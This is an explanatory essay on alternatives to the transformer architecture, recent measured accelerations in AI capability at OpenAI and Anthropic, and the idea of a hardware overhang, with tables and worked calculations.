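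The memory update involves only multiplication and addition, so a chip can combine the updates for many tokens without first computing what the memory contains. This is not possible with an LSTM, because it applies a non-linear function at every step.

The factor of 2 lets the layer track the cups. When k = (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1, the third step swaps two numbers in the memory. Without the factor, it would replace both numbers with their average. In Merrill's tests, a purely recurrent model without the factor got 22 percent of answers right after 128 swaps, barely better than guessing among five cups. With the factor, it was nearly perfect.

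But the recurrent model had poor recall. When asked for one entry from a list of 128 zeros and ones, it was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A transformer and a hybrid of the two designs were both almost perfect. The hybrid also solved a task that combines tracking with recall, which Merrill and colleagues prove neither the transformer nor the recurrent model can do alone (for the transformer, the proof again assumes the conjecture).

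A large test compared Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Olmo Hybrid, which replaces three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. Olmo Hybrid was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, with nearly the same data and settings as Olmo 3. It needed 35 percent fewer tokens to match Olmo 3's loss on web text and 49 percent fewer to match its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Compute fell by the same percentages.

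| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Finding facts in 64,000 tokens of text | 70.9 | 76.9 |

Merrill and colleagues report the last gain as 14.1 points, but that figure includes the effect of a new way of adapting the hybrid to long texts. When both models use the same method, the gain is 6.0 points. The layers they replaced had used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last few thousand tokens, so Olmo 3 was already more efficient than a standard transformer.

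These savings amount to a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 to 2, which is respectable for a single change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the gain from six years of improvements to published model recipes at 3.7, although they measured it on far smaller models. But training compute grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in about four to six months, and according to Gundlach's curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 3,200-fold at 10^22 FLOP.

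The transformer owed that lead to a steeper loss curve. But when Merrill and colleagues fitted scaling laws to hybrids and transformers of up to a billion parameters, they found no clear difference in slope. They found, however, that hybrids use data more efficiently, and project that a hybrid would need 1.7 times fewer tokens at 7 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. Their projection for loss at a fixed compute budget is less certain. At 10^22 FLOP, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.04 lower, but the range includes zero.

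Results from pure recurrent models are another reason for caution. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compared DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention in small models of increasing width. DeltaNet's perplexity was 2.8 lower than attention's at a width of 128 and 1.1 lower at 512, but very slightly higher at 1,024. Recurrence seems to help most when the attention layers are too small to work well. The hybrid's lead in Merrill's experiments also narrowed with size, from 0.078 bits per byte at 60 million parameters to 0.013 at 1 billion on one set of tests, though closing a smaller gap in loss can still take a lot of compute.

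It is also unclear why hybrids do better. Merrill and colleagues suggest that language consists of many small tasks, and that a model learns a task from fewer examples if its architecture can express the solution compactly. Otherwise, it has to memorise something like a lookup table. This explanation is plausible, but their own results partly contradict it. Without the factor of 2, hybrids lose most of their ability to track state but still learn from ordinary text about as well as with it.

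Speed is the less disputed advantage. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) timed a training step on passages of 32,000 tokens at 3.4 seconds for a model with attention throughout, 1.6 seconds for a hybrid and 1.0 second for a purely recurrent model. Partly for this reason, many open models are already hybrids, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron series. The large experiment in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), on models with 31.6 billion parameters, compares only hybrids, which all have the same few attention layers and differ only in the recurrent part.

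Nobody has found a way to drop those remaining attention layers without a loss in performance. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, Millidge argues that this is expected because a fixed-size memory can't hold all the information in a growing text unless the added text is redundant. Hybrids therefore reduce the computation for long texts by a constant factor, but the computation for the remaining attention still grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention has the same drawback. It uses a small attention layer that needs little computation to select which earlier tokens the main layer reads. Millidge still expects sparse attention to extend usable texts to more than 10 million tokens.

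### Models that keep learning while they run

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) let a model train on the text it is reading. They start from a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens.

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one as it goes.
2. The program computes the loss on these predictions and adjusts some of the weights to reduce it, exactly as in pretraining.
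3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

The weights can thus retain information from text that has left the attention window. Only the last quarter of the network's blocks change, and each of those has a fixed part that protects what the model learned in pretraining.

Doing this to an ordinary model barely helps, because its starting weights aren't suited to the procedure. Tandon and colleagues therefore run the same procedure during training. They let the model adapt to a passage, measure its average loss as it adapts, and adjust the starting weights so that it adapts better next time.

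The paper's largest comparison used models with 3 billion parameters and 164 billion tokens of text. The adapting model had a slightly lower loss than a transformer with full attention. It kept that lead on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. At that length, it also ran 2.7 times as fast as the transformer. Its lead shrank as model size increased to about 760 million parameters, then roughly levelled off.

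But the model can't look things up. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and asked for it at the end.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share still in the attention window | Full attention | Adapting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 6% |

The adapting model's success rate almost exactly equals the share of the text its attention could still reach. So the weight updates preserved the gist of the earlier text well enough to improve predictions, but did not help the model recall specific details. People forget details too, but a model reading a contract or a large program has to retain them.

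Titans, a design Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, does the updating in a separate memory, a small network that learns to produce the right value for each key while the model runs. *Decision Titan* (2026) describes three ways to attach this memory: as extra context for attention to read, as a gate on attention's output, or as its own layer before attention. Titans also has a mechanism for forgetting, and its updates carry some momentum from earlier ones.

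Google did not release the code for Titans. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt it from the description and tested it on filling in missing words, forecasting and recommending products. Adding the memory consistently gave better results than attention alone, but the whole system did not always beat established methods, which they attribute to the way it splits the input into chunks. By October 2026 researchers were trying the design elsewhere. *Decision Titan*, for example, applies it to reinforcement learning from recorded data.

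*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to a range of memories that change at different speeds. Its model, Hope, is meant to absorb new information without losing the old. The paper treats forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity, since a network of fixed size has to discard something to make room.

These designs address the complaint that current systems stop learning once people start using them, but the published tests are far from showing that they solve the problem. A text of 128,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, while a person who starts a new job keeps learning for years.

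### Small networks that loop

A network can also do more steps in sequence by running the same layers repeatedly. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the company Sapient Intelligence introduced in June 2025, does this with two small modules, one of which updates several times for each update of the other. After each round of updates, the model produces an answer, then starts another round from where it left off. It has only 27 million parameters, but it scored about 40 percent, more than much larger language models of the time, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

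The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured a score of 32 percent on hidden puzzles and then looked for the source of the gains. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only about 5 points. The repeated rounds mattered far more, with the first extra round adding 13 points. Much of the score came from training on the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles. A model trained only on those examples got 31 percent, while one also trained on other puzzles got 41 percent.

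Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reached a similar conclusion by simplifying the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model (October 2025) has a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters and scored 45 percent on the same puzzles. It solved 87 percent of very hard sudokus, compared with 55 percent for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

The hierarchy was therefore not the important part, and an ordinary transformer can also loop. These networks also learn one kind of puzzle at a time, from examples in a fixed format. Their results show that a small network can do a lot of computation if it runs for long enough, but they are weak evidence about language or general knowledge, which take many parameters to store.

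### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Yann LeCun's proposal for a world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, changes what the network predicts. In the version for video, training works roughly like this:

1. Hide part of a video clip.
2. Have one network, the encoder, turn the visible part into lists of numbers, its representation.
3. Have a slowly changing copy of the encoder do the same for the hidden part.
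4. Train a predictor to guess the hidden part's representation from the visible part's.

The network doesn't have to predict individual pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. The copy changes slowly to stop the encoder from giving every clip the same representation, which would make prediction trivial.

To control a robot, researchers also give the predictor the robot's actions as input. A planning program can then use the predictor to test many sequences of actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (June 2025) on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings, which was enough for a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data.

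The most direct comparison with token prediction comes from VL-JEPA (December 2025), a model from a group at Meta that connects images and video with text. With the same image encoder and training data, predicting representations of the text worked better than predicting its tokens and took half as many trainable parameters. The tasks were mostly describing and classifying what a camera sees, so the result can't be assumed to hold for mathematics or programming. The encoders in all these systems are transformers, so if JEPA succeeds, it will replace next-token prediction but not the transformer.

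### What a newcomer has to beat

The transformer keeps improving, and a successor has to beat it with all its improvements included. Millidge describes architecture research as a search for whatever currently prevents further scaling, and most of the solutions so far have been additions to the transformer. Sharing stored keys and values among attention heads increased the length of text a model can use from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Mixture-of-experts designs increased the size of the largest models from hundreds of billions of parameters to around 10 trillion.

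Most proposed changes to the transformer fail early. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published modifications under the same conditions and found that many gave no improvement. Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the test with 19 newer modifications in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). At 1.2 billion parameters, only two gave a clear improvement, each by less than one percentage point. One of the two then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

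Loss was a poor predictor of the failures. A model whose attention used a simpler scoring function had a loss only 2.4 percent worse than the standard model's, but its accuracy on tests was 16 points lower.

Zhao and colleagues trained every modification with the same settings, which may have put those that need different settings at a disadvantage. One modification they tested was hyper-connections, which give the layers several parallel channels for passing information instead of one. They found that it reduced accuracy by 2 points and made the larger model unstable. Millidge considers a later version highly effective in practice, because a single channel becomes too narrow in very large models. They could both be right, since hyper-connections, like QK-norm, may help mainly in large models. If so, the inventor of such a modification has to persuade someone to pay for a much larger test.

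Chips also constrain the choice of architecture. Millidge ranks reading memory as the scarcest resource on current Nvidia chips, followed by arithmetic and then storage. Good designs use more of the plentiful resources to save the scarce ones, as mixture-of-experts models do by storing many weights and using few at a time. On chips from Groq and Cerebras, which keep their memory on the processor, storage is the scarcest resource and reading memory the most plentiful, so a design ideal for them could poorly suit the hardware most laboratories own.

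A new architecture also has to work in the training that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid with the parts of Olmo 3's later training that come before reinforcement learning. It kept its lead in knowledge, but scored 10 percent on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, compared with 20 percent for Olmo 3. They had reused training examples chosen for Olmo 3, and think that examples chosen for the hybrid would help.

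Part of the problem was software. Small rounding errors build up in a recurrent memory as the model writes, and the standard optimisations for running models made them worse. Turning off the optimisations restored the scores but slowed the hybrid to between half and nine-tenths of Olmo 3's speed in one benchmark. Even so, the hybrid uses less memory, so fewer chips can handle the same number of attempts. For a full run of reinforcement learning with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues project 58,900 GPU-hours for the slowed-down hybrid and 73,800 for Olmo 3.

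None of these problems looks fundamental, and engineers will probably solve them for hybrids because hybrids are already popular. A more unusual design would face similar problems with far fewer people working on them.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022 the researcher Jonathan Frankle bet another researcher, Sasha Rush, that on 1 January 2027 a transformer-like model would still hold the best results on most benchmark tasks in natural language processing. Rush had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model from a university laboratory with a fairly small budget, and wanted to believe that such a group could overturn the field.

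Rush already expected to lose. In a CS224U *Podcast episode* (2022), he explained that companies have to plan very large training runs years ahead, which makes them conservative, and that chip makers would build the transformer into their hardware. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that the core design had not changed in any important way.

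Frankle is very likely to win the bet, with less than four weeks left before the deadline. In 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the chance of a transformer win at 90 percent. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* gave it 64 percent in April 2026. One of them had stopped betting on Rush because they thought researchers were abandoning the search for new architectures in favour of better reinforcement learning.

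Much of the remaining doubt is about what "transformer-like" means. According to a trader who asked him, Rush accepts that a mixture-of-experts model counts if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids and got no ruling. The companies with the best models don't publish their designs, so even a clear rule about hybrids might not be enough to settle the bet.

### What should count as a paradigm shift

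Olmo Hybrid falls near the line between replacing the transformer and improving it, but on balance it is an improvement within the paradigm. It removes three-quarters of the transformer's attention layers, but the remaining quarter do work that nothing else in the network can do. The rest of the network is unchanged, developers train it in the same way, and its scaling curve seems to have the same slope as the transformer's. A recurrent model that needed no attention and kept its advantage as it grew would have a stronger claim to be a successor.

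New training methods are harder to classify, because possible successors are usually sorted by whether they still use attention. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer, distinguishes sceptics who blame the architecture of language models from those who blame their training. Tandon and colleagues describe handling long texts as a problem of continual learning rather than architecture. When they switched off the weight updates, their modified network performed almost exactly like a standard transformer.

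If a method like theirs became standard, training a model and using it would no longer be clearly separate. If JEPA became standard, developers would stop training their main models to predict the next token. Either change would replace the field's main training method and so count as a paradigm shift, yet Frankle would still win the bet. Reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning has changed what models can do more than any new architecture since 2017, but it supplements pretraining and has not replaced it.

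## Sudden jumps in the capability record

AI progress, by the usual measures, has sped up more than once since 2023. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. Anthropic's models seem to have started improving faster again in late 2025, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026.

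The sudden jumps are mostly changes of pace spread over several models. No single release on ECI came close to the largest jumps in the history of technology. The 2024 speed-up probably came from a new training method and from compute that developers could quickly shift to it. People disagree about what caused the two later speed-ups, largely because the companies keep the relevant data private.

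### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress well above where the earlier trend was heading. It gives the size of the jump in years:

size = (new record − record expected on the old trend) / yearly progress on the old trend

If chess ratings usually rise by 40 points a year and a new program beats the expected record by 200, the discontinuity is five years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that in 2007 the best rating on the Swedish list of chess computers jumped by a little over five years of progress. Each rating on that list is for a program running on a particular computer, so the jump alone doesn't show whether better software or a faster machine caused it.

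Jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified about five while its survey was still unfinished. The finished survey, from 2020, lists ten events that were each worth more than 100 years of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so the counts show that large ones happen but are weak evidence of how often to expect one in a typical technology.

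Ideas and size were both among the causes of the ten events. The first nuclear weapons depended on new physics, and the steamship *Great Eastern* was far bigger than any ship before it.

AI Impacts excludes rises from zero, because the first example of anything would count as infinitely many years of progress under this definition. The first AGI would raise the number of AGIs from zero to one, which is not very informative. If that AGI mattered much, it should also affect older and broader measures, such as how well people can turn resources into profit.

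AI Impacts also considered the argument that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, and that finding it would cause a jump. It thought this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and few caused large discontinuities. Deep learning may also already be that algorithm and need only more hardware and adjustment, in which case progress might stay smooth.

A sudden gain can be a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, and the two need different explanations. If a score normally rises by r points a year, a one-off jump of d points leaves it d points above the old line from then on. If the yearly rise doubles instead, the score gains a further r points on the old line every year, and after ten years it is ten years ahead. One unusually large training run can explain a jump, but a steeper slope needs a cause that keeps operating, such as budgets that grow faster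 or a quicker supply of ideas. With only a few models after the change, it is often impossible to tell which has happened.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A test score can also jump while the skill behind it improves smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of "emergent abilities", which are found in large language models but not in smaller ones. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Extending the scores of the smaller models would not have predicted this.

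Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the sharpness mostly came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets a whole ten-token answer right with a probability of roughly p^10. As p rises from 60 to 80 to 95 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6 to 11 to 60 percent. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

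They were right about the scoring, but people often need the whole answer to be correct. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and one false step invalidates a proof. What a system can usefully do may therefore change suddenly even if the system itself improved gradually. The forecasters who expected an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 had no partial score to show them how close the models were.

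These abilities came with scale. The GPT-3 models in Wei's example differed mainly in size, so the jump in their arithmetic scores didn't need a new idea.

### The faster rise of ECI from 2024

ECI is less vulnerable to this problem because it combines many tests of different difficulty. But its units still depend partly on the statistical model that joins the tests, so a different model could stretch the upper part of the scale and change how much progress appears to have sped up.

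Epoch AI examined 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet at some date, tried 5,000 dates, and chose the one with the smallest errors:

| | Best estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
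| Speed-up | 1.85x | 1.3x to 3.1x |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines fit the data better than one, with a Bayes factor of 5.7 after a penalty for the extra complexity. This is moderate evidence. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve, so the data may show gradual acceleration with no particular break.

Reasoning models are the most obvious explanation for the break, but OpenAI released its first ones on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated date and just outside the interval. They could still have caused it, because the fitted lines have to meet and so can't represent a jump in level. If reasoning models caused both a jump and a steeper slope, the best fit would probably bend too early.

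Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the early data and checking how well it predicted later models. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allow for a jump as well as a change of slope, did best on three of four measures. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

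Although o1 brought one of the biggest changes of method since the transformer, the jump was small by AI Impacts' measure, on which large discontinuities are worth decades of progress. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, beat the previous ECI record by almost six points, the largest step between records from GPT-4 to the end of 2025. Six points is about eight months of progress at the rate before the break, and o1 came three months after the previous record.

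Progress also didn't speed up on every measure. It accelerated on ECI, on an index of mathematics tests, and on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time. All three rely heavily on programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML covers only about a year before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

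### A new method with compute to spare

Three things changed at about the same time in 2024: developers relied more on reinforcement learning, models began writing out long reasoning, and companies used more compute for each answer. The first two are changes of method, and the third is a use of hardware that the new method made worthwhile.

A forum post called *METR Time Horizons* explains why the combination could raise the pace for only a few years. It estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, a laboratory can scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to its total compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds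 only about 9 percent to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

On this account, the idea came first, and developers could then exploit it quickly with existing computers. AI assistance probably did not cause the 2024 speed-up, because models at that time were not yet much help with research.

The industry-wide record may also obscure what happened inside each company. In November 2026 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, read the data as showing that each company sped up once, at a different date. If so, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the same change reaching one company after another. The industry-wide record follows whichever company is ahead, so its slope can also change when another company takes the lead.

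### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI that also covers its unreleased models.

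METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9x (95 percent interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

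It offers two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the 1.4 would be the more misleading figure. Nostalgebraist's reading suggests a third possible reason, which is that other laboratories may have sped up before October 2025, so a comparison that starts then would show only Anthropic's speed-up.

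The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out material that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. So METR had little reason to exaggerate, but readers have to trust its judgement about data they can't see. METR also notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

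### A larger model or a steeper slope

Some of the change could come from a single model, Claude Mythos, which began a new family above Opus, until then the largest. The scores of Anthropic's released models alone could mean that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

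The 1.9 may still combine a one-off gain with a more modest lasting one. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data well, though this was an informal exercise on a handful of points.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure doesn't show how much compute the company spent on finding better methods.

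### AI assistance or research compute

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

If the estimate is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers enormously. Cotra (2026) examines the implications in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.

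1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old pace and total progress doubles, methods have to speed up by more than a factor of two. They would have to improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds.
2. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Taking a range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up gives 4 to 9 times as much labour.
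3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so today's figure has to be higher still, perhaps about 10.

Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. But participants in METR's early 2025 study overestimated how much AI helped them, so self-reports are weak evidence of how much AI helps.

Tadepalli replies that growth in R&D compute explains much of the acceleration. Cotra's second step assumes that only labour departed from its old trend. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out Tadepalli's explanation, because a laboratory can keep its final training runs the same size and still use far more compute for experiments.

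Tadepalli's model has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R and D compute. Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If labour alone explained the speedup, effective labour would have to be about 5.3 times what the old trend implied. If Anthropic also had twice the research compute that the trend implied, 3 times the labour would be enough. AI would still be a large help, but much less than Cotra's figures suggest.

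This disagreement bears on whether hardware or ideas set the pace. AI systems have begun to increase the supply of ideas if METR is right, whereas a good part of Anthropic's extra ideas came from using more chips if Tadepalli is right. Anthropic could do a lot to settle the disagreement by publishing how much compute it used for experiments each quarter.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published 13 pretraining losses, starting with GPT-3.5's, measured on held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the losses, excluding an unreleased model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

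By mid-November the second line had fallen by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. So on this measure OpenAI's recent progress is about as large as the chess jump of 2007, though it was spread over several models.

The shape of the curve is open to doubt. The held-out text is small, so a few unusual files could affect the results. Toby Ord also worries about a measurement artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts there is one. His worry would be justified if newer models had trained on more code resembling OpenAI's own, because that would lower their loss on this text more than on other text.

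OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Suppose a file has a total surprisal of 900 bits under the old model, and the old tokenizer cuts it into 1,000 tokens, for a loss of 0.90 bits per token. A better model needs only 870 bits, but the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, so the loss per token rises to 0.92 even though the model has improved. If uncorrected, the tokenizer change could make the early line too flat. But it happened in 2024, so it can hardly explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

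The slow early line may also reflect OpenAI's choices about which models to build. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had a loss of about 0.876, roughly the same as GPT-5.5 more than a year later. A record of the lowest loss so far would therefore show a drop a year before the break that METR found. OpenAI could already reach that loss in early 2025, but only with a larger model.

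gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation for the break than a sudden burst of ideas. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, on this account, and fixed the problem with a model called Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the accumulated improvements and use computing power that had been waiting for a working recipe.

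If so, the steep line mostly reflects catching up. Averaged from GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, METR's two lines give a fall of about 0.05 a year, a little over twice the early rate and about a third of the recent one. If gw is right, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out. The explanation relies on outside knowledge of OpenAI's plans, and gw presents it as the default unless another theory does better. I expect the next few models to be the best test.

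### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss figures, going back to the first Claude model of 2023. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, because each company measures loss on its own code.

The last three points on Anthropic's curve are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A steep fall in loss at a second company, on different text, makes it less likely that OpenAI's recent gains come only from a quirk of its held-out code. But one model is not enough to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, and gw's story about a two-year backlog is specific to OpenAI.

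### When loss and capability disagree

Loss and capability often change at different times. oaoage gives these figures from Anthropic's paper:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. Anthropic's models improved less, but also with little change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

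Models can keep improving while the loss curve is flat, and loss can fall suddenly without a large jump in what models can do. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a developer can shift the loss by changing the mix of training text or the format of the evaluation.

The two measures disagreed in the opposite direction in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend and ECI did not. METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes it as a hypothesis that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while most capability tests let a model write at length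 before it answers. In 2024 and 2025, for instance, models may have gained mainly by using long answers better, which loss doesn't measure. If more of the gain in 2026 came from better prediction and less from longer reasoning, loss would fall sharply while ECI kept rising at much the same rate.

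## Hardware overhang: the argument, the models and the analogies

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that a new method or a lifted restriction could suddenly put to much better use. If AGI depends on a new idea, this stock grows until someone finds that idea.

Large training runs leave behind enough hardware to run many copies of the finished model. The idea that a new method could need only a tiny part of that hardware is much more speculative. A search through other technologies found hardly any cases of progress leaping ahead after a pause. Whether software alone could keep AI progress accelerating on fixed hardware depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and estimates of that rate fall on both sides of the threshold for sustained acceleration.

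People use the term for at least three situations:

| Situation | What would make a jump follow |
|---|---|
| **Copies.** By the time somebody builds a powerful AI system, there is enough hardware to run many of them. | Running a system takes far less compute than training it, many copies achieve much more than one, and nearly equal systems aren't already doing the work. |
| **Better method.** A new algorithm uses existing hardware far more efficiently. | Present methods waste most of their compute, the improvement comes nearly all at once, and it suits existing chips. |
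| **Pause.** Hardware improves while a ban or an agreement holds back AI development. | Chip makers keep up their pace without AI developers' orders, and the restriction ends quickly and completely. |

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI when the software is developed. It contrasts this with software that is ready before the hardware to run it is cheap, in which case the first powerful AI would be expensive and rare. LessWrong's entry on "computing overhang", a term that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used in 2012, is mostly about better methods. The two can occur together, since a method that needs less hardware also allows more copies to run on the same hardware.

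### How many copies a training cluster can run

A cluster that does 10^26 FLOP in 100 days runs at about 1.2 x 10^19 FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 x 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. Once training ends, the same cluster could produce about 58 million tokens per second. That is enough to run 5.8 million copies of the model at 10 tokens per second each, roughly three times the speed of ordinary speech.

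The number is so large because the model is trained on an enormous amount of text. By the usual rules of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token and running takes two. A cluster that trains a model on D tokens in T seconds can then generate about 3D/T tokens per second, whatever the model's size. The model in the example would have been trained on about 170 trillion tokens. If the developer had used the same 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 900 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens, the cluster could run only about 630,000 copies.

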